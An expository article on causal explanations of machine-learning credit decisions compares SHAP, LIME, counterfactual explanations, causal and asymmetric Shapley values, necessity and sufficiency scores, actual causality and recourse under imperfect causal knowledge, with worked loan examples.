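# Causal explanations of machine-learning decisions in deployed systems: evidence, errors and audits

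## What a causal explanation of a model's output claims

A causal explanation of a machine-learning output is a claim that changing certain factors would have changed that output. People argue most about outputs that are decisions about other people, and lending is the standard example. A bank trains a model on the records of past borrowers. The model then estimates the risk that a new applicant will not repay, using facts such as her income, her age and the share of her card limits that she has used. Each of these facts is a feature. The bank lends or refuses based on the estimate. Such models can combine many features in ways that even specialists struggle to follow, so researchers have developed separate methods for explaining outputs after the model has produced them.

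*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) lists three things a person might want from an explanation of a decision about them: to understand why it was made, to find grounds for contesting it, and to learn what to change to get a different result. A bank's explanation is often a single sentence that has to serve all three purposes.

Suppose a bank refuses an applicant whose credit cards are close to their limits and writes to her, "We refused your application because of your high card use." (US law requires lenders to give reasons of roughly this kind, in a letter called an adverse action notice.) She could take this to mean that the bank's program would have approved her if the number in the card-use field had been lower. She could also take it as a statement about her last two years, in which something drove her balances up, or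 as advice to pay down the cards and apply again.

A loan refusal raises three causal questions. The model question is which inputs the model responded to. The history question is what in the applicant's life led to those inputs. The recourse question is what she could do to get a different answer, recourse being the usual term for actions by which a person could obtain a better decision later. An answer to one question can be true while an answer to another is false. Karimi (2026), in *Position*, an essay arguing that explainable AI is a branch of causal inquiry, sorts questions similarly. "Why are most successful applicants male?" concerns the causal workings of the world, questions about feature weights concern the model, and "How can I change my loan rejection?" concerns a single decision. Karimi's last category also includes why the model decided as it did, which is useful to separate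 from what a refused borrower should do next.

### The model question: run the program again

A model is a program, so one can run it again with a changed input. Anyone with query access (the ability to send inputs to the model and see its outputs, but not its internals) can resubmit the refused application with card use changed from 90 per cent to 30 and every other field the same. If the model now approves it, card use made a difference to the decision. The experimenter does not need to know why people run up card debt.

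Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, distinguish the applicant's true card use, which is a fact about her finances, from the number entered in the field. Normally the two match, but an experimenter can change the number while her finances stay the same. The only causal knowledge this requires is that the inputs cause the output, which is how the program works. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024; XAI is short for explainable AI) states more bluntly that the causal structure under study is the model's and in principle has nothing to do with the one in the world.

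Changing one field at a time can hide a cause. If high card use and a short time in the job are each enough for a refusal, changing only one leaves the refusal in place, and a hasty experimenter concludes that neither mattered. Further runs that change both fields together can reveal the mistake. The experimenter can also invent impossible applicants, such as a 22-year-old with thirty years in the same job, and the model will still score them. Researchers disagree about whether an explanation should rest on such inputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes both positions. Janzing and colleagues recommend breaking the links between features in almost every use. An attribution is the number a method gives a feature for its share in an output, and critics concerned with risk management object that breaking these links produces implausibly large attributions for features that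 normally move together.

The experiment measures how the program behaves, however that dispute is resolved. *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (2024) calls the change in output a "model intervention effect" and warns that in general it does not indicate causality in real life.

### The history and recourse questions: a causal model of the world

Suppose the applicant lost her job. Her income fell, she put groceries on her cards, and the balances rose. The bank's file records her income and card use but not the job loss, so running the model again, however many times, won't reveal it.

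Adding the redundancy to the file would not settle the matter either. If losing a job raises the risk of default only by lowering income, a model that already has the income figure will not predict any better with the redundancy included and may give it no weight. Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *FADO*, treat this pattern as one of a few basic cases in which the features that help a prediction differ from those one would change to alter the outcome. The redundancy would therefore come close to last in an answer to the model question, even though it would come first in an answer to the history question.

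The recourse question, like the model question, asks what would flip the decision, but its answer also depends on the side effects of the applicant's actions. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) give an example in *Algorithmic Recourse*. An applicant earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank. The lender's program adds her salary to five times her balance and approves anyone who reaches $225,000, so she is $25,000 short. Experiments on the program show that she would be approved with either a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But if people in her position save 30% of what they earn, a $10,000 raise would also add $3,000 to her balance, which is just enough for approval. Someone who looked only at the program would tell her she needed a $25,000 raise, two and a half times the amount she actually needs.

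Side effects can also work against an applicant who follows the bank's advice. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, consider a program that uses both income and length of employment. Someone who raises her income by moving to a better-paid job resets her length of employment to zero, so she may meet the income target and still be refused again. Someone who waits for a raise gains on both features, so she needs a smaller raise than the bank's figure suggests.

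A person cannot act directly on every feature that can change. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera distinguish three kinds of features: immutable ones, such as race; ones that can change only through something else, such as a credit score; and ones that a person can act on directly, such as a bank balance. Sorting features this way requires assumptions about what causes what.

### The vocabulary of causal models

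A lender that notices in its files that borrowers with low card use rarely default has made an observation. Low card use tends to go with higher pay and steadier work, and any of these could explain the good record. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) describes an intervention as setting a variable to a chosen value, independently of its usual causes. If the lender picked borrowers at random and paid their cards down to 20 per cent of the limit, that would be an intervention, written do(card use = 20 per cent). Default among those borrowers might fall by much less than the files suggest, or not at all. The same distinction applies to questions about the model's output. Typing a number into a field is an intervention on the input, whereas comparing past applicants with different numbers is observation, which may be the only option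 for an auditor without query access.

A counterfactual claim concerns one case that has already happened, such as whether a borrower who defaulted last March with her cards at 90 per cent of their limits would have repaid if they had been at 20 per cent. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) follows the computer scientist Judea Pearl in placing three kinds of claim on the rungs of a ladder: that two things go together, that changing one changes the other, and that changing one would have changed the other in a particular case. Evidence for a claim on one rung is not enough to support a claim on the next. Even a perfect trial of paying down cards would show only the average effect, which may not hold for this borrower.

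Drawing causal conclusions without running a trial requires assumptions, which can be written down as a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows show which variables directly influence which. For the applicant, the graph might have arrows from job loss to income, from income to savings and from income to card use. Missing arrows are assumptions too. With no arrow from savings to income, the graph implies that a gift of money into her account would not change her salary.

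The arrows don't show how large each effect is. A structural causal model adds this information, with an equation for each variable and a noise term for everything else that affects it. Counterfactuals about an individual require such a model. In the salary example, the applicant would have $22,500 in the bank if she had saved exactly three tenths of her $75,000 salary. She has $25,000, so her noise term is $2,500, perhaps because of thrift or a gift from a relative. Working out this term from the facts is the first step. The second is to set her salary to $85,000, and the third is to recompute her savings with the same $2,500 added, which gives $28,000. This is an estimate of what she would have saved at that salary, not of the average savings of people who earn $85,000.

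An unmeasured confounder is a factor missing from the data that affects two variables and makes them correlated. For example, illness can increase credit card use, because people charge their medical bills, and can also cause them to miss rent payments. A bank that records no health data will see that high card use and missed rent tend to occur together, and may conclude that the card debt causes the missed payments. If illness is the actual cause of both, paying off the cards would do little to prevent missed rent.

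### Four ways in which a causal model is approximate

Nobody has the true causal model of a borrower's finances. Approximate models go wrong in different ways, and each has its own consequences.

Leaving out illness in the last example is harmful because illness affects two recorded variables, but many omissions are harmless. In *Causal Dependence Plots*, Loftus, Bynum and Hansen (2024) pair the model under study with a separate causal model of its inputs. They point out that explaining one feature requires causal information only about that feature and the variables downstream of it.

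The arrows in a causal graph may be wrong. Card debt can make people miss payments, and the charges on missed payments can add to card debt, so records in which the two rise together fit an arrow in either direction. More records don't solve this general problem. Karimi notes that even unlimited data often narrow the choice only to a family of graphs that imply the same statistical pattern.

A causal model can have the right arrows but the wrong equations. Suppose the applicant above saves one tenth of any raise instead of three tenths. Her extra $10,000 of salary then adds only $1,000 to her savings, which leaves her $10,000 short of the threshold, and the bank refuses her again even though she followed the advice fully. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2020) starts from the premise that the true model is generally unknown in practice.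 *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) adds that writing reasonable equations typically takes in-depth knowledge of the field, and that no automated check can establish whether the result is reliable.

The remaining kind of approximation is of the bank's program rather than of the world. The program may be too complicated to serve as its own explanation, so the explainer replaces it with a simpler model that a person can read and that behaves like the program in some respects. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, call this an explanation model. An explanation model can mislead people about the model question, which experiments could otherwise have answered.

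### SHAP, LIME and counterfactual explanations

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which builds a simple stand-in for the model for one application at a time. LIME makes many altered copies of the application, runs them through the model, and fits a weighted sum to the outputs, giving more importance to copies that are close to the original. The weights in that sum are the explanation, and they might show that, for applications similar to this one, card use counts strongly towards refusal and income counts weakly against it.

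SHAP, the family of methods and software that Lundberg and Lee introduced, starts from the model's average output, before using any information about this applicant. It then adds her features one at a time and measures how much each changes the expected output. The order can matter, because card use may change the expected output a lot if added before income but only a little if added after. SHAP therefore averages each feature's change over all possible orders. These averages are called Shapley values, after a formula from game theory for dividing a joint gain, and they add up to the difference between the average output and the output for this applicant.

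An attribution method has to assume something about the features not yet filled in, and the choice affects what the numbers mean. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) compare two options in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* An attribution that is true to the model gives zero to any feature the program never uses, while one that is true to the data can give credit to an unused feature because it is correlated with a used one. For a refused borrower, they prefer the attribution that is true to the model, because the aim is to explain this particular bank's program.

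A counterfactual explanation is a nearby input that would have received a different decision. In Wachter and colleagues' example, a lender refuses an applicant with an income of £30,000 but would have accepted the same applicant with £45,000. This is more precise than the usual adverse action notice, which may give only "income insufficient for amount of credit requested". But the explanation depends on what counts as nearby. A person has to decide whether another £5,000 of income is a bigger change than another six months in the job, because the program cannot determine this.

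The name can also cause confusion with the counterfactuals discussed on the previous pages. Wachter and colleagues define a counterfactual about the program's inputs, with all other variables held constant, which requires no knowledge of how the world works. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera therefore prefer to call such explanations contrastive. In their ordinary form, all three methods address the model question, and a reader who wants to use them for history or recourse also needs to supply a causal model of the world.

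These explanations are also local in this use, meaning that each explains one output. An overall explanation describes the model's behaviour across everyone it scores. *LIBERTy* (2026) matches local explanations with causal effects on an individual and overall explanations with causal effects on a population. Neither kind can replace the other. For example, a bank's model may rely on income for most applicants and still have refused an applicant with ample income because of her credit cards.

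### Faithful explanations and good decisions

Faithfulness, which some authors call fidelity, is the degree to which an explanation accurately reflects what the model does. Ribeiro and colleagues observe that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it describes the model completely, so they ask instead that it be faithful for inputs similar to the one being explained.

A perfectly faithful explanation may still describe a bad decision. Wachter and colleagues compare a model's output to a belief, which need not reflect reality, and give the example of trusting someone because they are a Capricorn. "Had you been a Capricorn, you would have got the loan" could accurately describe a foolish lending rule. The data may also be wrong. If an applicant's file mistakenly includes another customer's debts, the bank can accurately report that high card use decided the matter, even though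 her own card use is not high.

A model may also rely on a consequence of what it predicts, another pattern that Flaxman and colleagues identify. For example, debt collectors call people after they default. If a record of these calls gets into the training data, the model can use it to predict default very well. A faithful explanation will then rank the calls first, although stopping them would not make anyone repay.

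An accurate explanation does not show that a decision was fair. It may correctly report that the model relied on an applicant's postcode, which may stand in for ethnicity. She then has grounds for a complaint, which is one reason she wanted an explanation, but the explanation's accuracy does not justify the rule. A sound decision can also come with a false explanation. A bank may rightly refuse someone who could not have repaid, then send her a letter naming features that the model barely used. She might spend the next year trying to improve the wrong thing.

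## How causal explanations are computed

The Shapley formula underlies SHAP and several methods that try to build causal knowledge into attributions. It needs one ingredient, a function v(S), which is the expected output when only the features in the set S are known. With n features, the attribution to feature i is

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

The sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. The last bracket is the change in expected output when someone adds feature i to the features in S, and the factorials give the share of all orderings in which exactly those features come before i. With two features there are only two orderings, so the formula reduces to

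φ₁ = ½ (v({1}) − v(∅)) + ½ (v({1, 2}) − v({2}))

This averages what feature 1 adds when it comes first and what it adds when it comes second.

Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, lists the four conditions that single out this formula. The attributions add up to the total. A feature that never changes v gets an attribution of zero. Two features that always change v equally get equal attributions. The attributions for a sum of two functions are the sums of the separate attributions. These conditions determine how to share out v but don't define v. Someone still has to decide what values to fill in for the "unknown" features, because a program cannot run with an empty field.

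The marginal version fills the unknown features with values from randomly chosen applicants, regardless of the known values: v(S) = E(f(x_S, X_R)), where E is an average, x_S are this applicant's known values and X_R are a random applicant's values for the rest. The conditional version draws only on applicants who share the known values: v(S) = E(f(X) | X_S = x_S). The causal version draws on the population that would result if someone set the known features to those values: v(S) = E(f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)). This requires causal knowledge about the features. In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) chose the name "causal" because other researchers were already using "interventional" for marginal values. The conflicting uses of "interventional" still confuse readers.

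Frye, Rowat and Feige proposed an asymmetric version that keeps the conditional v but averages only over the orderings in which causes come before their effects.

### One applicant under each version

This loan example adapts a two-feature example that Heskes and colleagues work through in symbols. Suppose a bank's risk score is ten times card use, f = 10·x2. The bank also records income shortfall, x1, but the score does not depend on it. Both features are standardised, so 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. Their correlation is 0.8, and it arises only because a shortfall in income raises card use. An applicant has an income shortfall of 2 and card use of 1.5, so her score is 15. The average score is 0, which leaves 15 points to divide between the two features.

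In every version, the expected score is 0 when nothing is known and 15 when card use is known. It stays at 15 when income shortfall is also known, because the program reads only card use. The versions differ only in the expected score when income shortfall is known and card use is not.

The marginal version takes card use from a random applicant, and it averages 0, so the expected score is 0. Income shortfall adds nothing in either ordering, so card use gets all 15 points.

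The conditional version takes card use from applicants who also have an income shortfall of 2. Their average card use is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, so the expected score is 16. Income shortfall adds 16 points when it comes first and 15 − 15 = 0 when it comes second, an average of 8. Card use adds 15 when it comes first and 15 − 16 = −1 when it comes second, an average of 7.

The causal version gives the same result here. Setting everyone's income shortfall to 2 would raise average card use to 1.6, because income affects card use. The asymmetric version counts only the ordering with income first, so income shortfall gets 16 and card use gets −1. Card use gets a negative value, even though hers is well above average, because hers is 1.5 and people with her income shortfall typically have card use of 1.6.

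| Version | Expected score from income shortfall alone | Attribution to income shortfall | Attribution to card use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Conditional | 16 | 8 | 7 |
| Causal | 16 | 8 | 7 |
| Asymmetric | 16 | 16 | −1 |

The conditional and causal values agree only because income shortfall causes card use in the graph. If card use caused income shortfall instead, or if illness caused both, setting income shortfall to 2 would leave average card use at 0, and the causal values would be 0 and 15. The conditional values would still be 8 and 7, because they depend only on the correlation.

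They can also differ when income does affect card use. Suppose the program counted income too, with f = 10·x2 + 5·x1. Her score would be 25, and the attributions to income shortfall and card use would be 10 and 15 (marginal), 15 and 10 (conditional), and 18 and 7 (causal). High card use makes an income shortfall more likely, so the conditional attribution to card use includes some credit for that. The causal attribution does not, because setting her card use would not change her income. Parafita, Garriga and colleagues (2025), in *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference*, make the same point about a model of salaries: an employee's having a degree is evidence about her age, but granting her one would not make her older.

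Heskes and colleagues also split each attribution into a direct effect, through the feature's own field, and an indirect effect, through the other features. In the original example, all 8 points for income shortfall are indirect. For any model, marginal values contain only direct effects.

### The dispute over unknown features

Part of the dispute comes from a gap between SHAP's theory and its software. Lundberg and Lee defined v by conditioning, but conditional averages are hard to compute, so they used marginal averages as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues argued that the approximation was right and the definition was wrong. They hoped to stop other researchers from trying to improve SHAP with closer estimates of the conditional averages. In their account, typing in an income shortfall of 2 does not change the card-use field, so the values for that field should come from the whole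 population.

By this argument, the 8 points for income shortfall are a mistake, because the program never uses it. Janzing and colleagues explain that the points still satisfy the condition that a feature which contributes nothing gets zero. That condition applies to v, and under conditioning v changes when income becomes known, even though f does not depend on income.

Defenders of conditional values want this indirect influence to count. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) cites Adler and colleagues, who measure the information in a feature by how well the remaining features predict it. The classic use is to detect redlining, where neighbourhood is a proxy for race. An auditor looking for redlining would want race to get some credit even if the program never uses it. Likewise, the 8 points could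 show an auditor that a program with no weight on income still gives people with low incomes worse scores.

An argument by Rozenfeld, who works at the US bank Capital One, limits what one can infer from those 8 points. With two features, the conditional values are the average of the asymmetric values for the two possible directions of the causal arrow. In the example, an arrow from income to card use gives (16, −1), an arrow from card use to income gives (0, 15), and the average is (8, 7). The conditional values therefore combine two causal accounts that cannot both be true, and they would be the same if neither were true. This may not matter to an auditor who only wants to know whether income and scores are associated, but it matters a great deal to a borrower who wants to know why she was refused.

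Kumar and colleagues find serious faults on both sides. They object to marginal values because random values produce impossible applicants. If one feature is the product of two others, replacing it with a random person's value means it no longer equals that product, and the training data contained no such input. An explanation for an ordinary applicant then depends partly on how the program extrapolates. This does no harm in the card-use example, because the score is a straight line, but it could change the attributions in a more complicated program. Kumar and colleagues also cite work by Slack and colleagues showing that a developer can exploit the problem to hide discrimination. Rozenfeld accepts the problem but considers it a practical one, caused by sparse data or poor extrapolation, that better engineering can at least partly fix.

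Conditioning has practical problems too. Every set S needs its own conditional distribution, and with 20 features there are more than a million sets. The results also depend on which features the analyst lists, as Kumar and colleagues show by adding a redundant feature. Suppose the bank stores the same card-use figure in a second field, which the program ignores. The formula now divides the points among three features, so the conditional attribution to income shortfall falls from 8 to about 5.3, and the two card-use fields get about 4.8 each, or 9.7 together. The program, the applicant and her score are unchanged, so two fairness audits of the same program could disagree only because they listed different features.

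Heskes and colleagues propose causal Shapley values as an alternative. They agree that conditioning treats correlation as causation, but they think marginal values leave out too much. Their example is a model that predicts bicycle rentals from the season and the temperature. The temperature is 13 degrees on two days, one in autumn and one in winter. If the model uses only temperature, the marginal explanations for the two days are identical, although 13 degrees is warm for winter and cool for autumn. Causal values take the season into account, but only if the causal graph has an arrow from season to temperature.

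Heskes and colleagues also argue that asymmetric orderings are unnecessary for this purpose and have a drawback. Suppose a program outputs 1 when exactly one of two unrelated yes-or-no features is a yes. When the output is 1, each feature gets ¼. If the analyst then declares that one feature precedes the other, with an effect of zero strength, the asymmetric values change to 0 and ½, even though adding an arrow with no effect should not change them. They acknowledge, however, that when events unfold over time, people tend to blame the root cause, and the asymmetric result of 16 for income shortfall is closer to that habit than the causal result of 8.

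Much of this disagreement is about whether the attributions should address the model question or the history question. For the model question, 0 and 15 are correct, because changing the recorded income would not change the score. For the history question, giving 8 or 16 points to income shortfall is defensible only if low income drives card use. An error in the graph therefore leads to errors in the attributions.

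### Estimating do-based values

Calculating causal values requires the average score that would result from setting some features, but usually nobody has run that experiment. Recorded data can sometimes be used instead. In the salary example of Parafita and colleagues, age affects both education and pay. To estimate average pay if everyone had a degree, an analyst finds the average pay of graduates at each age, then averages those figures over the ages of the whole workforce. A formula like this, which turns a question about an intervention into a calculation from observed data, is called an estimand, and a question that has one is called identifiable.

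Each set S can require a different estimand, with its own fitted models. Parafita and colleagues avoid this by training a single structural causal model. They take the causal graph as given and train a flexible function, such as a neural network, for each variable until the whole model reproduces the distribution of the data. For each set S, they check that the question is identifiable, then fix the features in S, run the model forward many times and average the results.

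The trained equations can differ from the true ones and still give the correct answer. If a question is identifiable, its answer depends only on the graph and the distribution of the data, so any model that matches both will give the same answer. This guarantee assumes a correct graph, unlimited data and a model flexible enough to fit the data. It also assumes that every combination of feature values has some chance of occurring.

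Parafita and colleagues save some computation by assigning zero to any feature that is not a direct or indirect cause of the outcome, and by using an algorithm that reduces the number of sets to evaluate. They do not claim to avoid the exponential growth in the number of sets. The method of Heskes and colleagues requires less causal knowledge because it uses a partial ordering of the features rather than every arrow in the causal graph.

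### Necessity and sufficiency scores

Shapley values divide a score into points. Another approach is to estimate the probability that a decision would have been different. Galhotra, Pradhan and Salimi (2021), in *Explaining Black-Box Algorithms Using Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals*, do this with a system called LEWIS, after the philosopher David Lewis. Let x be a better value of some feature X and x′ a worse one. Let o be approval and o′ refusal, and let k be the applicant's other characteristics. The system computes three scores:

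- Necessity: Pr(o′ if X had been x′ | x, o, k)
- Sufficiency: Pr(o if X had been x | x′, o′, k)
- Necessity and sufficiency: Pr(o if X had been x, and o′ if X had been x′ | k)

The necessity score applies to people the bank approved, and the sufficiency score applies to people it refused. In an example based on German credit records, an approved applicant called Irrfan has a necessity score of 53 per cent for credit history, which is the probability that a worse history would have led to a refusal. Maeve, who was refused, has a sufficiency score of 28 per cent for the purpose of her loan, which is the probability that she would have been approved if she had wanted the money for furniture.

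Even a perfect trial does not generally determine these scores, because they are about people whose decisions are already known. Suppose a bank approves 40 of 100 applicants with high card use and refuses the other 60, but would have approved 70 if their card use had been low. If low card use never costs anyone an approval, those 70 include the original 40, and the other 30 come from the 60 refused. The sufficiency score is then 30/60, or 50 per cent. Without that assumption, the 70 could include all 60 refused applicants and only ten of the 40 approved, so the score could be anything from 50 to 100 per cent.

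Galhotra and colleagues call the assumption monotonicity. They prove bounds for the general case and exact formulas for the monotone one. The formula for sufficiency is

Suf = (A − Pr(o | x′, k)) / Pr(o′ | x′, k)

Here A is the approval rate that applicants with the worse value would have had with the better one (70 per cent in the example). It is estimated by comparing applicants who have the same values of c, the variables that the graph shows must be held constant: A = Σ Pr(o | c, x, k) Pr(c | x′, k). The necessity formula has the same form with the roles reversed: Nec = (B − Pr(o′ | x, k)) / Pr(o | x, k), where B is the refusal rate that applicants with the better value would have had with the worse one.

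Like causal Shapley values, these scores can be positive for a feature the program does not use. Galhotra and colleagues cite a *Wall Street Journal* investigation of an online shop that set prices by the customer's distance from competitors' stores. The program did not use income, but people with lower incomes tended to live further from those stores and so paid more.

On the German credit data, credit history and checking account status had nearly perfect sufficiency scores across the population, while necessity scores were low. Galhotra and colleagues find this plausible, because a good applicant usually has several things in her favour and losing one seldom reverses the decision. Plausibility is weak evidence that the scores are correct. They had no true scores to compare with on real data, so they generated synthetic data from known equations to make that comparison.

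### Recourse as an intervention

LEWIS computes recourse by searching for the lowest-cost change to the features a person can act on that has a high enough sufficiency score. It minimises Cost(a, â) subject to Suf(â) ≥ α, where a is the current values of those features, â is the new values and α is a probability that the user chooses. Suppose an applicant wants a sufficiency score of 0.9 and the bank approves 40 per cent of applicants like her. The change then has to raise that approval rate to at least 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.6, or 94 per cent. Galhotra and colleagues solve the minimisation as an integer program, an optimisation problem with yes-or-no choices.

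When the equations are known, the calculation can be specific to one person. Suppose the bank in the card-use example refuses anyone with a score above 10. A search over the program's inputs finds that reducing card use from 1.5 to 1 is the only remedy, and that no change to the income field would help. But if card use = 0.8 × income shortfall + a personal noise term, the applicant's noise term is 1.5 − 1.6 = −0.1. Reducing her income shortfall from 2 to 1.375 would lower her card use to 0.8 × 1.375 − 0.1 = 1, and the bank would approve her. This could be better advice if she can find extra work more easily than money to pay off her cards. It would be worthless if the correlation of 0.8 came from something else, such as illness.

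### Actual causes and responsibility

The but-for test is a simple way to find the cause of a single event. A factor passes if the event would not have happened without it. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, September 2026) describes a fictional bank for which the test fails. The Old Boys' Club Bank checks the credit of male applicants, lends to those who pass and rejects everyone else. Alice, who has bad credit, applies and is rejected. If she had been a man, the bank would have checked her credit and rejected her anyway. If her credit had been good, the bank would still have rejected her without checking it. Neither her gender nor her credit passes the but-for test, although the bank plainly rejected her because she is a woman.

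Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl defined "actual cause" in a way that handles such cases. In Halpern's later version, a factor is an actual cause of an outcome if both occurred and changing the factor would change the outcome while some set of other facts, called the witnesses, stays as it actually was. The cause must also contain no unnecessary parts. Alice did not fail a credit check. If that fact stays fixed and her gender changes, the bank lends to her, so her gender is an actual cause of her rejection. Her credit is not an actual cause under any choice of witnesses. For Bob, a man with bad credit, credit is an actual cause of the rejection and gender is not.

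This definition only determines whether a factor is a cause. Chockler and Halpern added a degree of responsibility, 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other variables one must change before the outcome depends on the factor. When high card use and a short time in the job are each enough for a refusal, each has a responsibility of ½. A factor has a responsibility of 1 if the outcome depends on it without changing any other variable.

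Viswanathan and Zick (2021) adapt these ideas in *Model Explanations via the Axiomatic Causal Lens* to explain model outputs. They look for minimal causes, the smallest sets of features for which some feasible change would flip the decision. Requiring the change to be feasible rules out advice such as adding a billion dollars to a bank balance. They then score each feature in one of three ways. The responsibility index favours features in small sets, the Holler-Packel index favours features that appear in many sets, and the Deegan-Packel index reflects both. Viswanathan and Zick do not use witnesses, however. With gender and credit as the only features, the one minimal cause of Alice's rejection is the pair, so both features get the same score.

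### What Shapley values give for Alice

Urbaniak and colleagues also consider a version of the bank whose decisions are partly random. Half of the applicants are women, and half of each sex have bad credit. The bank checks a random 20 per cent of women and 90 per cent of men, and rejects everyone it does not check. It lends to 5 per cent of the men who fail the check and rejects 10 per cent of the women who pass. A man therefore has a 90 per cent chance of a loan if his credit is good and 4.5 per cent if it is bad, while a woman has an 18 per cent chance if her credit is good and none if it is bad.

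For Alice's rejection, the Shapley attributions are 0.174 to credit and 0.107 to gender. The marginal, conditional and causal versions give the same values because gender and credit are unrelated among these applicants. Credit gets the larger attribution, even though the bank most likely never looked at Alice's credit, because the formula compares her with the average applicant, and half of all applicants are men, whose credit matters a great deal.

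Whether this ranking is wrong depends on how someone uses it. Changing only Alice's credit would raise her chance of a loan from zero to 18 per cent, while changing only her gender would raise it to 4.5 per cent. The LEWIS formula would give the same figures as sufficiency scores. So credit belongs first on a list of single changes that would help her. But the ranking misleads anyone who reads it as the reason for the rejection, and a discrimination complaint would depend on that reason.

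The researchers then add a third feature, which records whether the applicant failed a credit check. Nobody with good credit can fail the check, so that combination has no expected outcome. One common form of SHAP, which treats all unknown features as independent, requires an expected outcome for it, so the attributions are undefined for both Alice and Bob. Causal Shapley values exist for Alice and still attribute more to credit (0.176) than to gender (0.097). They are undefined for Bob, because fixing his failed check while letting his credit vary produces the impossible combination. A real program would return some number for such an applicant, but no data from past borrowers would support it. The example also violates Parafita and colleagues' condition that every combination must have some chance of occurring.

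Urbaniak and colleagues propose a measure called probabilistic causal impact, which averages over many possible sets of witnesses instead of searching for one that works. To score Alice's gender, the analyst randomly draws a set of suspected causes that includes gender, a set of witnesses to hold at their actual values, and values for the model's noise terms. The analyst then runs the causal model once with the suspected causes at their actual values and once with them changed. The score reflects how often, over many draws, Alice is rejected in the first run and accepted in the second.

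| Measure | Alice: gender | Alice: credit | Bob: gender | Bob: credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values (two features) | 0.107 | 0.174 | −0.107 | 0.343 |
| Probabilistic causal impact, no witness | 0.210 | 0.240 | 0.038 | 0.228 |
| Probabilistic causal impact, failed check as witness | 0.263 | 0.199 | 0.019 | 0.119 |

With the failed check as a possible witness, the new measure ranks gender above credit for Alice and still ranks credit above gender for Bob. Without it, the measure ranks Alice's credit first, as Shapley values do. The improvement therefore comes from the analyst's decision about which facts to hold fixed, and an analyst who did not know how the bank screens applicants might not choose the failed check. The measure also requires a complete causal model with equations and noise terms, which is more than causal Shapley values need.

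The sampling method's main advantage over exact actual causality is speed. With a one-hour limit, an exhaustive search for actual causes ran out of time at about 17 variables, while the sampling method reached between 73 and 145, depending on its settings. However, it can miss a cause that only a rare set of witnesses would reveal. The researchers also ran it on a property valuation model in commercial use, where it spread responsibility over more variables than SHAP did. Nobody knows the true causes in that model, so the run shows that the method is feasible at that scale but not that its answers are right.

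## Mathematical results on wrong or incomplete causal graphs

A causal attribution depends on the bank's program and on a causal graph of its applicants. Anyone with query access can check how the program behaves, but the graph is usually an assumption. In the card-use example, a graph with an arrow from income shortfall to card use attributed 8 points to income shortfall and 7 to card use. Changing only that arrow changes the main reason given for the applicant's score.

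### Three graphs behind one correlation

The program still computes ten times card use. The applicant still has an income shortfall of 2 and card use of 1.5, and the two features still have a correlation of 0.8. At least three sets of equations would produce such records:

- Low income drives card use: card use = 0.8 × income shortfall + noise (variance 0.36).
- Card use drives low income, perhaps because debt makes people ill and they work less: income shortfall = 0.8 × card use + noise (variance 0.36).
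- An unrecorded illness drives both: each feature = 0.894 × illness + its own noise (variance 0.2).

The Shapley formula for two features uses four expected scores. Three are the same under every graph: 0 with neither feature set, 15 with card use set to 1.5, and 15 with both features set. The fourth, the expected score under do(income shortfall = 2), is 16 under the first graph, as before, and 0 under the other two, where income has no effect on card use.

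| Graph | Attribution to income shortfall | Attribution to card use |
|---|---|---|
| Low income drives card use | ½(16 − 0) + ½(15 − 15) = 8 | ½(15 − 0) + ½(15 − 16) = 7 |
| Card use drives low income | ½(0 − 0) + ½(15 − 15) = 0 | ½(15 − 0) + ½(15 − 0) = 15 |
| Illness drives both | ½(0 − 0) + ½(15 − 15) = 0 | ½(15 − 0) + ½(15 − 0) = 15 |

A letter that gave one main reason would name low income under the first graph and high card use under the other two. Income and illness could also both affect card use. If raising someone's income shortfall by 1 raises her card use by b on average, the attributions are 10b for income shortfall and 15 − 10b for card use. Income shortfall is then the main reason only if b is above 0.75, so nearly all of the 0.8 has to be causal.

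More records of the same kind would not help identify the right graph. If the noise terms follow a bell curve, the averages, variances and correlation describe the data completely, and these are identical under all three graphs. Data on a million more applicants would give a more precise estimate of the 0.8, but every graph predicts 0.8. To settle the matter, the bank could raise the incomes of randomly chosen borrowers and see whether their card use falls, or find out which change came first in each borrower's life.

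### Recourse without the true equations

A bank that has the correct causal graph still cannot promise a refused borrower that a course of action will work. Karimi and colleagues prove this in their work on recourse under imperfect causal knowledge, using two structural causal models that share a graph. Each person in these models has a hidden number, drawn evenly from 0 to K. In certain circumstances, the first model sets a variable, say savings, to the hidden number, while the second sets it to K minus the hidden number. Both rules spread savings evenly from 0 to K, so the models predict the same distribution of recorded data and the same average result for any experiment.

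The two models give different answers for individuals. Suppose one woman's record shows that her hidden number is 0. If she had made the change described in the example, her savings would have been 0 according to the first model and K according to the second. A lender that requires savings of K would refuse her under the first model and approve her under the second. No experiment can distinguish the models, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the change.

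Karimi and colleagues conclude that, in general, only someone who knows the true equations can guarantee recourse, whatever the amount and type of data. The exception is an action that does not affect other features. Even knowing the equations may not be enough, because a person's noise terms cannot always be determined exactly from her record.

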